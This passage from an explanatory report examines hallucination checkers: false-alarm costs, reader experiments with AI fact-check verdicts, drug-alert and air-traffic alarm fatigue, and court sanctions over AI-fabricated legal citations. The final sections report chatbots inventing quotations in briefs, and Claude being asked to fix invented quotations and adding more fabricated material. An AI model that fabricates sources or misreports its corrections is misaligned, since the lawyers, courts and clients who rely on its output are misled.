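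A retry also gives the checker another chance to miss a hallucination. If the model repeats the same false claim and each check independently catches it 80% of the time, one retry raises the share of false claims that reach the user from 20% to 36%. The developer would need a stricter threshold to keep that share at 20%, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

### Losses that nobody records

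Users may notice a wrong answer and complain, but when the checker blocks a correct one, they see an apology or an error message and can't know that the answer was right. The complaints a company receives will therefore mostly be about missed errors, which gives it a reason to tighten the checker's threshold and no obvious reason to loosen it.

Vendors' advice can have the same bias. AWS suggests that a customer-facing financial application may need a high threshold because it can tolerate less inaccuracy. But a high threshold also blocks more answers, which can include correct information that bank customers need about their fees. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) does account for false blocks, but as extra work for a reviewer. When a chatbot blocks answers with no reviewer involved, a false block leaves the user without a correct answer.

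A search found no measured rates of wrongly blocked answers in live use. The available figures come from tests, and some are of little use for estimating false alarms. For example, *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that an agent's output checks identified hallucinations with more than 95% accuracy. Accuracy combines false alarms and missed errors, so if 5% of answers are hallucinated, a checker that never flags anything is also 95% accurate. *Comparative Framework Analysis* reports 73% precision and 69% recall for a filter that looks for fixed patterns, tested on deliberately difficult cases. It cautions that the filter's error rates on real traffic are unknown.

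The consultancy Caylent found some evidence of this problem when it tried Amazon's check on a chatbot for a legal services firm. In Caylent's *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Seima Saki reports that the check worked well on short, isolated questions, but that well-grounded answers often scored low in longer conversations. Caylent used the scores for monitoring. If it had used them to block answers, users would have lost more correct answers the longer they talked. Saki gives no rates, and Caylent sells custom systems like the one it built to replace the check. The project may also have used the Classic version, which AWS doesn't recommend for conversation.

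Companies could measure the loss by keeping the blocked answers and having someone read a sample. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that records flags without blocking anything, so customers can look for false alarms before launch. HaluGate's log-only setting serves the same purpose. If about 18% of flags were correct, reading 200 randomly chosen ones would give an estimate of that share within roughly five percentage points and take about ten hours.

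After launch, the records may lack the detail a reviewer needs to tell whether a flag was right. OpenAI recommends turning off the checker's explanations in live use, which cuts the median delay by 40% on average. The checker then returns only its verdict and confidence, without the reasoning or a list of the statements it flagged, so a reviewer would have to repeat the whole check.

Showing the answer with a warning avoids the hidden loss because the user can still read and check the answer. Whether this is better than blocking depends on how people respond to warnings, including wrong ones.

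## What readers do with right and wrong warnings

A warning leaves the decision to the reader, so it is useful only if people judge answers better with it than without it. Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, tested this with a chatbot that answered questions from a US history textbook. Participants took a quiz of 18 multiple-choice questions and saw the chatbot's answer to each. Six answers were correct, six had low-level hallucinations (a changed detail or slanted wording), and six had high-level ones (plainly false statements). One group saw no warnings, and another saw a standard notice like ChatGPT's, which says that it can make mistakes. The third group saw warnings tailored to the specific problems in an answer. The table gives the share of questions each group got right:

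| Warning | No hallucination | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 100% | 89% | 81% |
| Standard | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |

The study had only 18 participants. If each group had six people, each percentage would be a count out of 36 answers, and all nine percentages fit that. On that basis, tailored warnings beat the standard notice by only three answers on low-level hallucinations and four on high-level ones. They beat having no warning by nine answers at each level, which is more convincing. Zhu and colleagues' significance test covers the three groups together, so it doesn't show that tailoring helps.

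The study also can't show how false alarms affect readers. Zhu and colleagues report no wrong warnings, and they don't say what the tailored-warning group saw beside the correct answers. That group's perfect score on correct answers would mean much more if some of those answers had carried a mistaken warning.

A general notice on every answer seems to do little harm to the correct ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers, 12 of them hallucinated, on a 5-point scale. About half saw a notice on every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. With the notice, the average rating fell from 2.56 to 2.30 for major hallucinations and from 3.29 to 3.13 for minor ones, while genuine answers stayed at about 4.0. The benefit was small. People who saw the notice recognized 32% of the minor hallucinations, compared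 with 25% for those who didn't, and they were just as willing to like and share hallucinated answers.

Other general labels do more damage. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers doubted headlines labeled "AI-generated" even when the headlines were true or written by people, because they assumed that AI had done all the work.

A checker's flag is a stronger warning than either kind of label because it marks a specific statement as probably wrong. A reader who believes a false alarm will doubt a true statement.

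### True headlines that ChatGPT called false

Most of the evidence on wrong verdicts comes from fact-checks of news, which assess truth rather than groundedness. The reader's position is similar, because in both cases a program gives a verdict on a statement and the reader decides whether to believe it.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each one, and a third could click to see it. The researchers later added a fourth group, who saw fact-checks written by a person.

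ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. If "unsure" counts as wrong, its accuracy was 52%, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzes the data.

Among people who had to see ChatGPT's assessments, belief in the four true headlines it labeled false was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the control group, and belief in the two false headlines it labeled unsure was 9.12 points higher. DeVerna and colleagues report no other significant changes in belief from this comparison, so the 18 correct "false" verdicts had no clear benefit. Both significant results are based on very few headlines, and other headlines might have given different figures.

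DeVerna and colleagues also measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's assessments did not change it significantly, while the human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. The human fact-checks were all correct, and they told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. Readers weren't told who had written them. For these reasons, the difference doesn't show that readers prefer human checkers.

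Letting readers choose whether to see a verdict did not solve the problem. People who revealed ChatGPT's assessment of a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. The assessments probably didn't cause this difference. People may have checked headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored verdicts they didn't like.

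### Newer models and the same mistakes

DeVerna and colleagues collected ChatGPT's assessments in early 2023, and DeVerna told PsyPost that this version was "now outdated" (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*). The closest follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Chatbots* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used a much better checker, a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. In the study, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a 5-point scale, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and rated it again.

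The chatbot began each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Depending on the experiment and on whether it used left-leaning or right-leaning news sources, it was right about 80 to 91% of the true headlines and 85 to 91% of the false ones. The table shows the average change in trust after each verdict:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
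| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The newer model made fewer mistakes, but readers still believed them. A wrong "False" verdict lowered trust in a headline slightly more than a correct one did, perhaps because people trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their ratings had further to fall. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference.

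ChatGPT 3.5's uncertainty had raised belief in false headlines, but in both of these experiments an "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in them. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that a story was possible before adding that it had no information about it, which a reader could take as mild support. "Unverifiable" sounds more like a criticism, and in the first experiment it also lowered trust in true headlines. Developers who add a middle verdict, as HaluGate's did, should therefore test what readers think it means.

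One weakness of the study by He and colleagues is that every participant rated each headline before and after using the chatbot. Some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tested 1,592 Americans and found that AI fact-checks had effects on the accuracy of their beliefs comparable to those of professional fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, but not when they knew it came from the chatbot Perplexity. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), warnings credited to AI were slightly more effective overall than those credited to other sources, including fact-checkers. DeVerna and colleagues'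 disappointing result is therefore probably due more to the poor accuracy of ChatGPT 3.5 than to any reluctance to listen to AI.

### When most flags are wrong

Half of the headlines in DeVerna's and He's experiments were false, a much larger share than the share of false claims in most chatbots' answers. The earlier example of 1,000 claims, with 27 correct flags and 97 false alarms, is more realistic. If each flag changed trust as much as a "False" verdict did in He and colleagues' first experiment, the correct flags would remove about 21 points of trust from hallucinations (27 × 0.78), and the false alarms would remove about 93 points from sound claims (97 × 0.96). Lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 2% would reduce the loss for sound claims to about 19 points, slightly less than the trust removed from hallucinations.

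This is only a rough guide, since people may react differently to a flagged sentence than to a political headline. Lowering trust in a hallucination by one point may also do more good than lowering trust in a sound claim by one point does harm, particularly in medicine. Readers may develop alarm fatigue, as some hospital staff have with drug alerts.

Flags can also affect how much readers trust unflagged claims. In a discussion of warning labels, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the implied truth effect, in which people trust unlabeled content more because they assume it has passed a check. In the 1,000-claim example, most of that extra trust would be deserved, since 97% of all the claims are sound, compared with 99.7% of those the checker passes. But three of the unflagged claims are hallucinations, and a reader who would otherwise have looked up an important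 number may no longer do so.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation might help a reader notice that a verdict is wrong, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates AI-written answers to difficult math and science problems and asked them to decide whether each answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not easily solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people.

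| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A one-sided argument mostly made people more willing to say yes. Participants also rated it the most helpful explanation, so users' ratings are a poor way to choose one. Arguments on both sides seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but the improvement over no explanation was only about seven answers in 100, which could easily be chance.

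Palod and colleagues tested answers rather than a checker's verdicts, but a reader who can't verify a verdict is in much the same position. Si, Goyal and colleagues studied fact-checking directly in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They compared language models' explanations with search engines as aids for 80 online workers. The main limitation, given in the rest of the title, is that the models don't help when they are "Convincingly Wrong".

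Readers do better when they can easily see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two documents the system had used were available in the same window. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

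Explanations made no significant difference to these rates. Each participant saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the system's uncertainty, or neither. Those who saw neither opened more of the documents, which may have made up for the missing explanation. Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to sources.

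Participants used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they had up to five minutes per claim, were told that the evidence was reasonably reliable, and could choose more research without penalty. They used 63% of the verdicts that the system gave with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, so displaying an uncalibrated score could mislead them.

A checker that compares a claim with a source already has the relevant passage, so it can easily show that passage beside the flag. If it flagged a correct figure only because the figure is formatted differently in the source, a reader could see the mistake at once. Medical false alarms would be harder to spot, since the reader may not know which patients a recommendation covers. Showing evidence only beside flags doesn't help readers catch hallucinations the checker missed.

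### Trust in the checker and in the chatbot

Zhu and colleagues write in their summary that warnings may reduce trust in the system, but in their results, people who saw tailored warnings trusted it 0.67 points more on a 5-point scale. Trust is hard to interpret here partly because the same system wrote the answers and issued the warnings. A participant could have trusted it more as a checker and less as a writer, and a single question can't separate the two. One participant asked why a system that knew enough to warn them didn't just give the right answer.

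Experiments on warnings can measure how accurately readers judge a statement, how much they trust the checker, and how much they trust the system that wrote it. After a correct flag, a reader should doubt the statement, trust the checker a little more and trust the writing system a little less. After a false alarm, only trust in the checker should fall. But a reader who doesn't recognize a false alarm will wrongly doubt the statement, trust the checker a little more and trust the writing system a little less.

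Warren and colleagues measured trust in the checker with a questionnaire. People who trusted the checker more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match) and used the evidence less often (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups, which seems to contradict the first figure. Those three correlations average −0.29, so they probably describe use of the evidence. If so, within each group, people who trusted the checker more tended to look less often at the documents that could have exposed its mistakes.

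When readers judge answers more accurately, they can also think less of the system that wrote them. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate nine chatbot answers, six of them hallucinated. One group saw only the answers, another also saw search results about each question, and a third ran the searches themselves.

| Average rating out of 5 | Answers only | Search results shown | Own search |
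|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Overall opinion of the chatbot | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both kinds of search helped people recognize hallucinations, but only searching for themselves made them more confident in genuine answers. About 91% of the searches in both groups included a correct answer, so the quality of the results doesn't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system offers evidence for its own claims. A checker from the company that runs the chatbot may have the same trouble reassuring readers about a sound answer.

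People were right to rate the chatbot lower, because two thirds of its answers were wrong. Even 3.33 out of 5 looks too high. But a company that judges its product by user satisfaction might see the drop as a reason to remove the search results, even though these had helped people judge the answers.

People also differ in how they react to learning about hallucinations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About half (49%) said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some appear to have lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example. A convincing false alarm could also reduce someone's trust in a chatbot that had made no mistake, but none of these experiments wrongly flagged a chatbot's answers and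 then asked people what they thought of it.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how trust in a checker changes over time. Participants judged at most 40 statements in one session, and none of the studies reports telling them during the task which verdicts were wrong. Someone who uses a checker every day has more chances to discover that a flag was mistaken, and may then read later flags more carefully or stop reading them.

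## What frequent false alarms did to hospital drug alerts

Doctors have worked with automated warnings for years, so their experience can show effects that a single-session experiment with readers cannot. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, hospital software compares the order with the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a recorded allergy, a risky combination with another drug, or a dose that looks too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and go ahead, often after picking a reason from a menu.

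*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million drug alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications in two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts each on average, and prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found an overall override rate of 79.8%.

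Alarm fatigue is the usual explanation for why clinicians override so many drug alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook the alerts that could prevent harm. But a careful doctor will also override most alerts if most of them are useless.

### When an override is the right decision

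Many drug alerts need no action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, either someone was already dealing with the problem or the alert was not relevant to that patient. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would therefore have overridden 91% of them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

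Software that checks for drug interactions over a fixed, broad period raises false alarms, according to *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024). It may, for example, warn about a drug the patient has already stopped taking. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports the same fault at a large teaching hospital, where the software also ignored details such as the patient's heart readings. One pairing of blood-thinning drugs produced half of the hospital's 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

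Other reviewers have been far more critical of doctors. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or physicians judge whether overrides were appropriate. The individual studies gave these results:

| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83–100% |
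| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% |
| Risk to older patients | 14–57% |

The studies behind these ranges covered different alerts and patients, and each set its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so careless judging doesn't explain the ranges. Two teams with several members in common studied outpatient alerts from 2009 to 2011. One judged 12% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. The other judged 68% appropriate, even though it had sampled the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*).

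The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are also hard to verify. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but it is only a promise to watch the patient. If a doctor adds the heart drug verapamil for a patient who takes digoxin, and nobody then measures the digoxin level, the override can cause serious harm. Poly and colleagues also describe a patient who developed a rash after a clinician overrode an allergy alert for the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction.

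### Harm after a wrong override

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues summarize. The study counted actual and potential injuries from drugs after alerts were overridden. It found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For alerts about kidney function, the rates were 30.8 and zero.

These numbers show that the reviewers could separate dangerous overrides from fairly safe ones, but not how many of the dangerous ones resulted from fatigue. A doctor may also make a wrong decision after reading an alert carefully, and a patient who is sicker to begin with may be more likely to be injured whatever the doctor does.

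The alerts' overall benefit to patients is also uncertain. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies, seven of them randomized trials, that compared care with and without interaction alerts in 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that a prescriber would make the intended change. The odds of the targeted drug interactions were 14% lower with alerts, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. This estimate is too imprecise to show that the alerts are useless, and prescribers may have removed much of the potential benefit by overriding them.

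### Measuring fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue in measurable terms. That review used the number of alerts, which measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than the response to alerts. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

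Ray and colleagues argue that a tired doctor would override every type of alert at a similar rate. If rates differ a lot between types, doctors are probably still telling the alerts apart, even if they misjudge some of them. The difference affects the remedy, because fewer alerts would help a tired doctor, but one who underestimates a particular interaction needs a clearer explanation of the danger. Comparing override rates isn't conclusive, though, because a doctor could also learn to dismiss one familiar type on sight while reading the others.

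Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Someone must judge the responses both at baseline and later, which takes much more work than counting clicks, but this would distinguish a doctor who has become careless from one who was right to dismiss most alerts from the beginning.

### Fewer alerts and clearer priorities

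Hospitals can reduce useless alerts by correcting the rules that produce them. At the teaching hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, fixing a single rule could have removed up to half of the most severe alerts, provided someone first checked which of them mattered.

Another approach is tiering, which sorts alerts by severity and interrupts the doctor only for the serious ones. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes how Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that both used a service to check drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 34% at the one that did not. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and acceptance would also be 100% if the software gave doctors no way to continue with the order.

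Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops, which are alerts that block the order, for harmful drug interactions and for some alerts about kidney function and older patients, because doctors often override these wrongly. But in some of the studies they reviewed, most overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. Hard stops on all interaction alerts would have blocked many sound prescriptions, so a hospital would need to limit them to drug combinations that are almost never justified.

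### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and misses should affect people differently. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency to take no action while the system gives no alert. A doctor complies by changing a prescription after an alert, and relies on the system by assuming that an order without an alert is safe.

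In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make people trust alerts less without affecting their trust in silence. Misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them.

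One group had no help with the gauge. A second had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Detection score | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
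| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score rises as people report more real failures and fewer that didn't happen. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely scored lower than students with no alarm, and they took more than twice as long to respond. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Students whose alarm often missed failures caught 95% of the missed failures themselves, and they responded to a real alarm as fast as the group with the perfect alarm.

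False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance, contrary to the theory. Even while the alarm was silent, the false-alarm group did significantly worse at the joystick task than the perfect-alarm group, probably because they kept looking at the gauge. They didn't need to look until the alarm sounded, because their system never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system.

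A less worrying explanation is that this alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student who glanced at the gauge early was preparing for something that nearly always happened. The two groups with unreliable alarms also didn't differ significantly on the joystick task, so the evidence against false alarms is weaker there than on the gauge. Other laboratory studies have found that misses can reduce compliance too.

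### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

The slow responses in that experiment are an example of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond late or not at all to true alarms after hearing many false ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real operations, using radar data surrounding 495 alerts that warned controllers two aircraft might come too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

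At centers with more false alerts, controllers didn't act on more of the alerts. But there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts, and they responded no more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. In a companion paper covering five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

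This is good evidence that false alarms don't always make professionals careless. Controllers have a radar display and are trained to find conflicts without the alert. Doctors can be in a similar position when an alert reminds them of a drug interaction they already know about. A student trying to read an awkward gauge while steering a moving target has much less information to work with.

More than half of the alerts in this study were also true, which may have been enough to keep controllers' attention. But Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of alerts of the same kind were nuisances. Their estimate depends partly on how often controllers responded, so it may include true alerts that controllers ignored. The proportion was far higher in West African airspace, where experts in *The impacts of systematic false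 alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. Controllers there saw only two true alerts in 11 months, so the American results are weak evidence of how people respond under those conditions.

### Which mistakes people dislike more

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, found that people objected more to misses than to false alarms, although the opposite might be expected if false alarms do more damage. In three experiments, each with 33 people who were not railway experts, participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone that a simulated AI system had supposedly detected, and participants rated its performance from 0 to 100.

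In the second experiment, flawless detection scored 95.1 on average. Highlighting an object as if it were a person lowered the score to 78.8, while missing a person who was hard to see lowered it to 65.3. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the score by only another 6.4 points.

The ratings depended mostly on danger. The system scored 38.3 when it missed someone on the tracks close to the train, and 80.1 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks. Participants made this distinction even though Müller had told them the system could not assess danger. For people and objects away from the tracks, misses scored worse than false alarms only at close range.

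These findings don't contradict the laboratory results, because Müller's participants judged a system without having to work with it. A false alarm gave them no extra work, whereas the students had to stop and check the gauge. Müller also points out that the mistakes were easy to see, and that an earlier study found easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. Someone choosing a hallucination checker from a demonstration is in much the same position as Müller's participants. A missed error may shock the buyer, who may hardly notice the false alarms that a reviewer will later have to clear every day.

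### How far the comparison with hallucination checkers goes

Hallucination checkers are most like drug alerts in that few of their warnings are useful. The false-alarm-prone system in the laboratory and the American air traffic alerts were right more than half of the time, much more often than many checkers would be on ordinary text.

| Warning system | Share of warnings that were correct or needed action |
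|---|---|
| Laboratory alarm prone to false alarms | 56% |
| American air traffic conflict alerts | 55% |
| Hallucination checker in the 1,000-claim example | 22% |
| Drug interaction alerts for older patients | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on citations, if 1% are hallucinated | 5% |
| West African air traffic conflict alerts | 0.6% |

The shares don't all measure the same thing. An interaction alert can be correct but unnecessary because the doctor has already adjusted the dose, whereas the person who receives a correct hallucination flag usually didn't know about the error. Doctors' override rates may therefore exaggerate how often reviewers would dismiss correct flags.

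A checker's flag is also often easier to verify than a drug alert. To judge an alert, a doctor may need the patient's history, recent test results and a prediction of how the patient will react. A reviewer can often just compare a flagged date or name with the source passage, although this advantage is smaller for medical answers and obscure references.

Some uses of a hallucination checker interrupt people as drug alerts do, but others don't. A warning that appears while someone is writing or reading competes with that task, while flags in a review queue can wait until the reviewer has time. But a reviewer who works through the queue all day has no other task to give them a break from it, and may see far more false alarms than a doctor who receives a few with each patient.

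The effect on reliance could be useful to an editor. Looking at the gauge while the alarm was silent took the students' attention away from the joystick, but an editor with a similar distrust of the checker might open the sources of unflagged sentences, which is the only way to catch what it missed. The editor could just as easily switch the checker off.

None of these studies followed people who use hallucination checkers, so the comparison can suggest what might happen but not how quickly or how often. To find out, a company could adapt Ray and colleagues' measure by adding known hallucinations to the text its reviewers check and recording what share of the correct flags the reviewers uphold in the first weeks and again months later.

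The override rate alone would be a poor substitute. In the 1,000-claim example, a perfect reviewer would dismiss the 97 false alarms out of 124 flags, an override rate of 78%. A tired reviewer who also dismissed five of the 27 correct flags would lose nearly a fifth of the hallucinations the checker had caught, but the override rate would rise only to 82%.

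## Lawyers who relied on software to check their citations

Some lawyers have taken the absence of warnings from a checker as proof that their citations were sound, which Meyer and colleagues would call reliance. Doctors make the opposite mistake when they see many useless drug alerts and learn to dismiss them. The consequences of reliance are unusually visible in court filings, because a judge can look up any cited case and may then publish an account of what went wrong.

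### Noland v. Land of the Free

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, appealed after losing a suit over unpaid wages and commissions. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He then filed the enhanced briefs without reading them. The California Court of Appeal's opinion of September 12, 2025, lists Claude, Gemini and Grok among the tools he relied on. *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), from the transport association APTA, reprints the opinion in full.

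The opening brief quoted earlier cases 23 times, and 21 of the quotations were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more. Most of the cases were real, but the quoted words were not in them. For example, the brief quoted a 1989 decision, *Heckert v. MacDonald*, as calling for sanctions against "frivolous litigation tactics". Neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in *Heckert*, which is about whether a real estate broker should pay someone's attorney fees.

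The court fined Mostafavi $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion, and had the clerk send another to the State Bar. It called the amount conservative because he had shown remorse and said he had not meant to deceive anyone. He said he hadn't known that AI invents sources, but the court answered that judges and newspapers had discussed the problem for years. He also said that real cases supported his points even where the brief cited the wrong ones, but the court replied that finding those cases was his job. Under its rule, no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

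James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that "AI cannot verify AI" and that the four platforms amplified each other's fabrications. The court's opinion doesn't establish that, because it doesn't report what Mostafavi asked the other platforms to do or how they answered. They may have missed the false quotations, added some, or raised flags that he ignored. The *HALLMARK* tests are better evidence of how well such models check citations.

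### What a pass is worth

A checker's passes are less reliable when the text contains more errors. In the 1,000-claim example, nearly all of the passes were right. If the same checker (90% recall, 10% false-positive rate) had examined Mostafavi's 23 quotations, it would have passed about two of the 21 false ones and about two genuine ones, so about half of its passes would have been wrong. It would also have correctly flagged about 19 quotations, which should have alarmed anyone who read the flags.

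In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit adopted the *Noland* rule and held that citing a single fake case can justify sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors. A lawyer told another court that he estimated 90% of his citations were accurate. The court called that "simply unacceptable" and fined him $5,000, according to Above the Law.

Repeated automated checks may add little, as a New York case from February 2026 shows. Steven Feldman, defending a company accused of trademark infringement, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He testified that he had put it through three rounds of AI review, using the research service vLex, the cite checker Paxton AI, and then AI again. Feldman never checked the citations himself, according to Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

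A single checker with 90% recall would have only a 23% chance of catching all 14 fakes (0.9 multiplied by itself 14 times). Three such checkers whose mistakes were independent would together have a chance of nearly 99%. If Feldman's account is true, his three rounds of checking either were far from independent or did not test whether the cases existed. He had told another lawyer that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations" (Westlaw is a large commercial database of cases), so a pass from them was no evidence that a Westlaw citation was real.

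Feldman also suggested that the automated check had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe him, largely because his account was incoherent. Software that rewrites text can introduce errors, though, as the cardiology audit found. In *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk reviewed a brief that Claude had written and found invented quotations. The lawyer listed the errors for Claude and trusted it to fix them, but Claude invented more material, and the clerk had checked only the earlier draft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) takes its title from the judge's description of the result.

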